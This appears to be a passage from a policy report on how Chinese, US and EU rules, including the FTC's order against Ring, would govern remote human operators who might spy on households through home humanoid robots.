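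The ethics standard would require informed consent, deletion of data within set periods and automatic safeguards in private settings, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Those safeguards would be stronger than anything in the Ring order if they had to switch off an operator's view in a bathroom. Two of the other standards, which cover sensitive personal data and data recording, may matter more for audit logs.

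The published summaries of China's proposed ethics standard for humanoid robots do not mention people who control the robots remotely. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026) lists duties for "operators", but the term almost certainly means companies rather than the people at the controls, because the article places operators between manufacturers and regulators, and Xinhua's Chinese report uses a word for running a service.

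One proposed rule would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on, so that people don't mistake them for humans. This could mislead a household during a remote session, when a human is looking through the cameras, unless the robot also announced that. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry call for human oversight of robots, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Human oversight is a sensible safeguard against a faulty machine, but it doesn't help if the overseer is dishonest.

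The ethics standard would also give every robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident. The technology site ITHome reported that a related draft from November builds this code from the robot's manufacturer, product type and serial number. Because the code identifies only the robot, investigators would still need an audit log with the operator's number to find out who was driving it at a given time.

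Chinese rules could affect robots in American homes. Unitree, which makes the hardware Tau builds on, is among the firms drafting the ethics standard, and it may prefer to build one design for every market. But Tau's operators and servers would remain outside Chinese law.

### Operators abroad and outside contractors

If an operator in Manila spies on a family in Ohio, American police may identify the suspect and still struggle to bring a case. Extradition usually requires conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and a misdemeanour such as voyeurism in California generally doesn't qualify. Philippine authorities could prosecute, but the victim and the robot's logs are on another continent. It is easier to take action against the company, as the FTC did with Ring, some of whose contractors were in Ukraine.

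The GDPR applies to a company that offers NEO to households in Prague, even if its operators sit in California. If a European subsidiary runs the service and a separate American company supplies the operators, letting them see the video also counts as a transfer abroad. The companies then need a legal basis for the transfer, often standard contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The paperwork gives a Czech customer rights against the companies, but it does not ensure that anyone supervises the operators while they work.

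Using contractors can also help a company avoid liability. US employers are generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but courts often treat sexual misconduct as outside the job. Companies are usually liable for even less of what independent contractors do. A victim may therefore have to prove that the company was careless in choosing or supervising the person. The Ring order closes much of this gap by applying its access limits to both employees and contractors.

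In September 2026, the Chinese law firm Han Kun proposed a sensible test that would assign responsibility according to who decides how to use the data, who sets a robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the evidence of what it did. A robot company that hired operators through an agency would still meet all four criteria, so it should be responsible for what the operators do.

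### Who has to tell the victim

Most victims will not learn of the misuse unless the company tells them, and American law often does not require it to. California's breach-notification law, for example, covers only listed types of data, such as names with account numbers, and ordinary video of someone's bedroom is not on the list. An operator who only watches may not have "acquired" any data either.

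The standard notice under the Ring order also did not tell customers whether employees had watched them. The order required Ring to email everyone who had an account before February 2018, but the letter said only that a few employees had "viewed customers' videos without their permission" several years earlier. Ring itself may not have known which customers they had watched.

The GDPR is much better for victims. It treats unauthorised access by staff as a breach. The company responsible for the data (the controller) must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Someone watching a customer undress would surely count as high risk. A contractor that discovers misuse must tell the controller, so it cannot lawfully keep quiet to protect its contract. But a company that never checks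 its logs may never learn of the misuse, and so never have to report it.

### Late penalties and lasting controls

The Ring employee watched women's recordings in the summer of 2017. The court entered its order in June 2023, and the FTC announced $5.6 million in payments to customers in April 2024, according to Law360 (2024). A start-up under pressure to ship its first robots may not worry much about a penalty six years away.

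Ring's $5.8 million payment was less than $6 for each of the million or more indoor cameras it had sold. If a robot company expected a one-in-ten chance of the same penalty, the expected cost would be $580,000, perhaps less than a year's pay for three security engineers. The payment alone is therefore not enough to support the statement by Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, that the order "makes clear that putting profit over privacy doesn't pay".

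Having to delete models is a far bigger threat to a robot company than a fine, and investors would notice that risk sooner. Ring had to destroy any model developed even partly from the recordings in question, unless its chief executive swore that this was technically infeasible. Tau trains on video from its customers' homes, so a similar order could force it to retrain the software its business depends on.

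Ring had voluntarily narrowed staff access by early 2019, but no outsider could hold it to those limits. The court order makes them binding until 2043, so a judge can hold Ring in contempt for breaking them. This came too late for the women the employee watched, but it is an improvement for Ring's current customers.

Laws can also change a product before anyone misuses it. TechRadar reported that Sony could not sell an earlier home robot in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. That law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000 without proving a financial loss. A similar law for remote viewing inside homes, if it also required companies to tell everyone whom their staff had improperly watched, would give 1X and Tau a reason to restrict access now.
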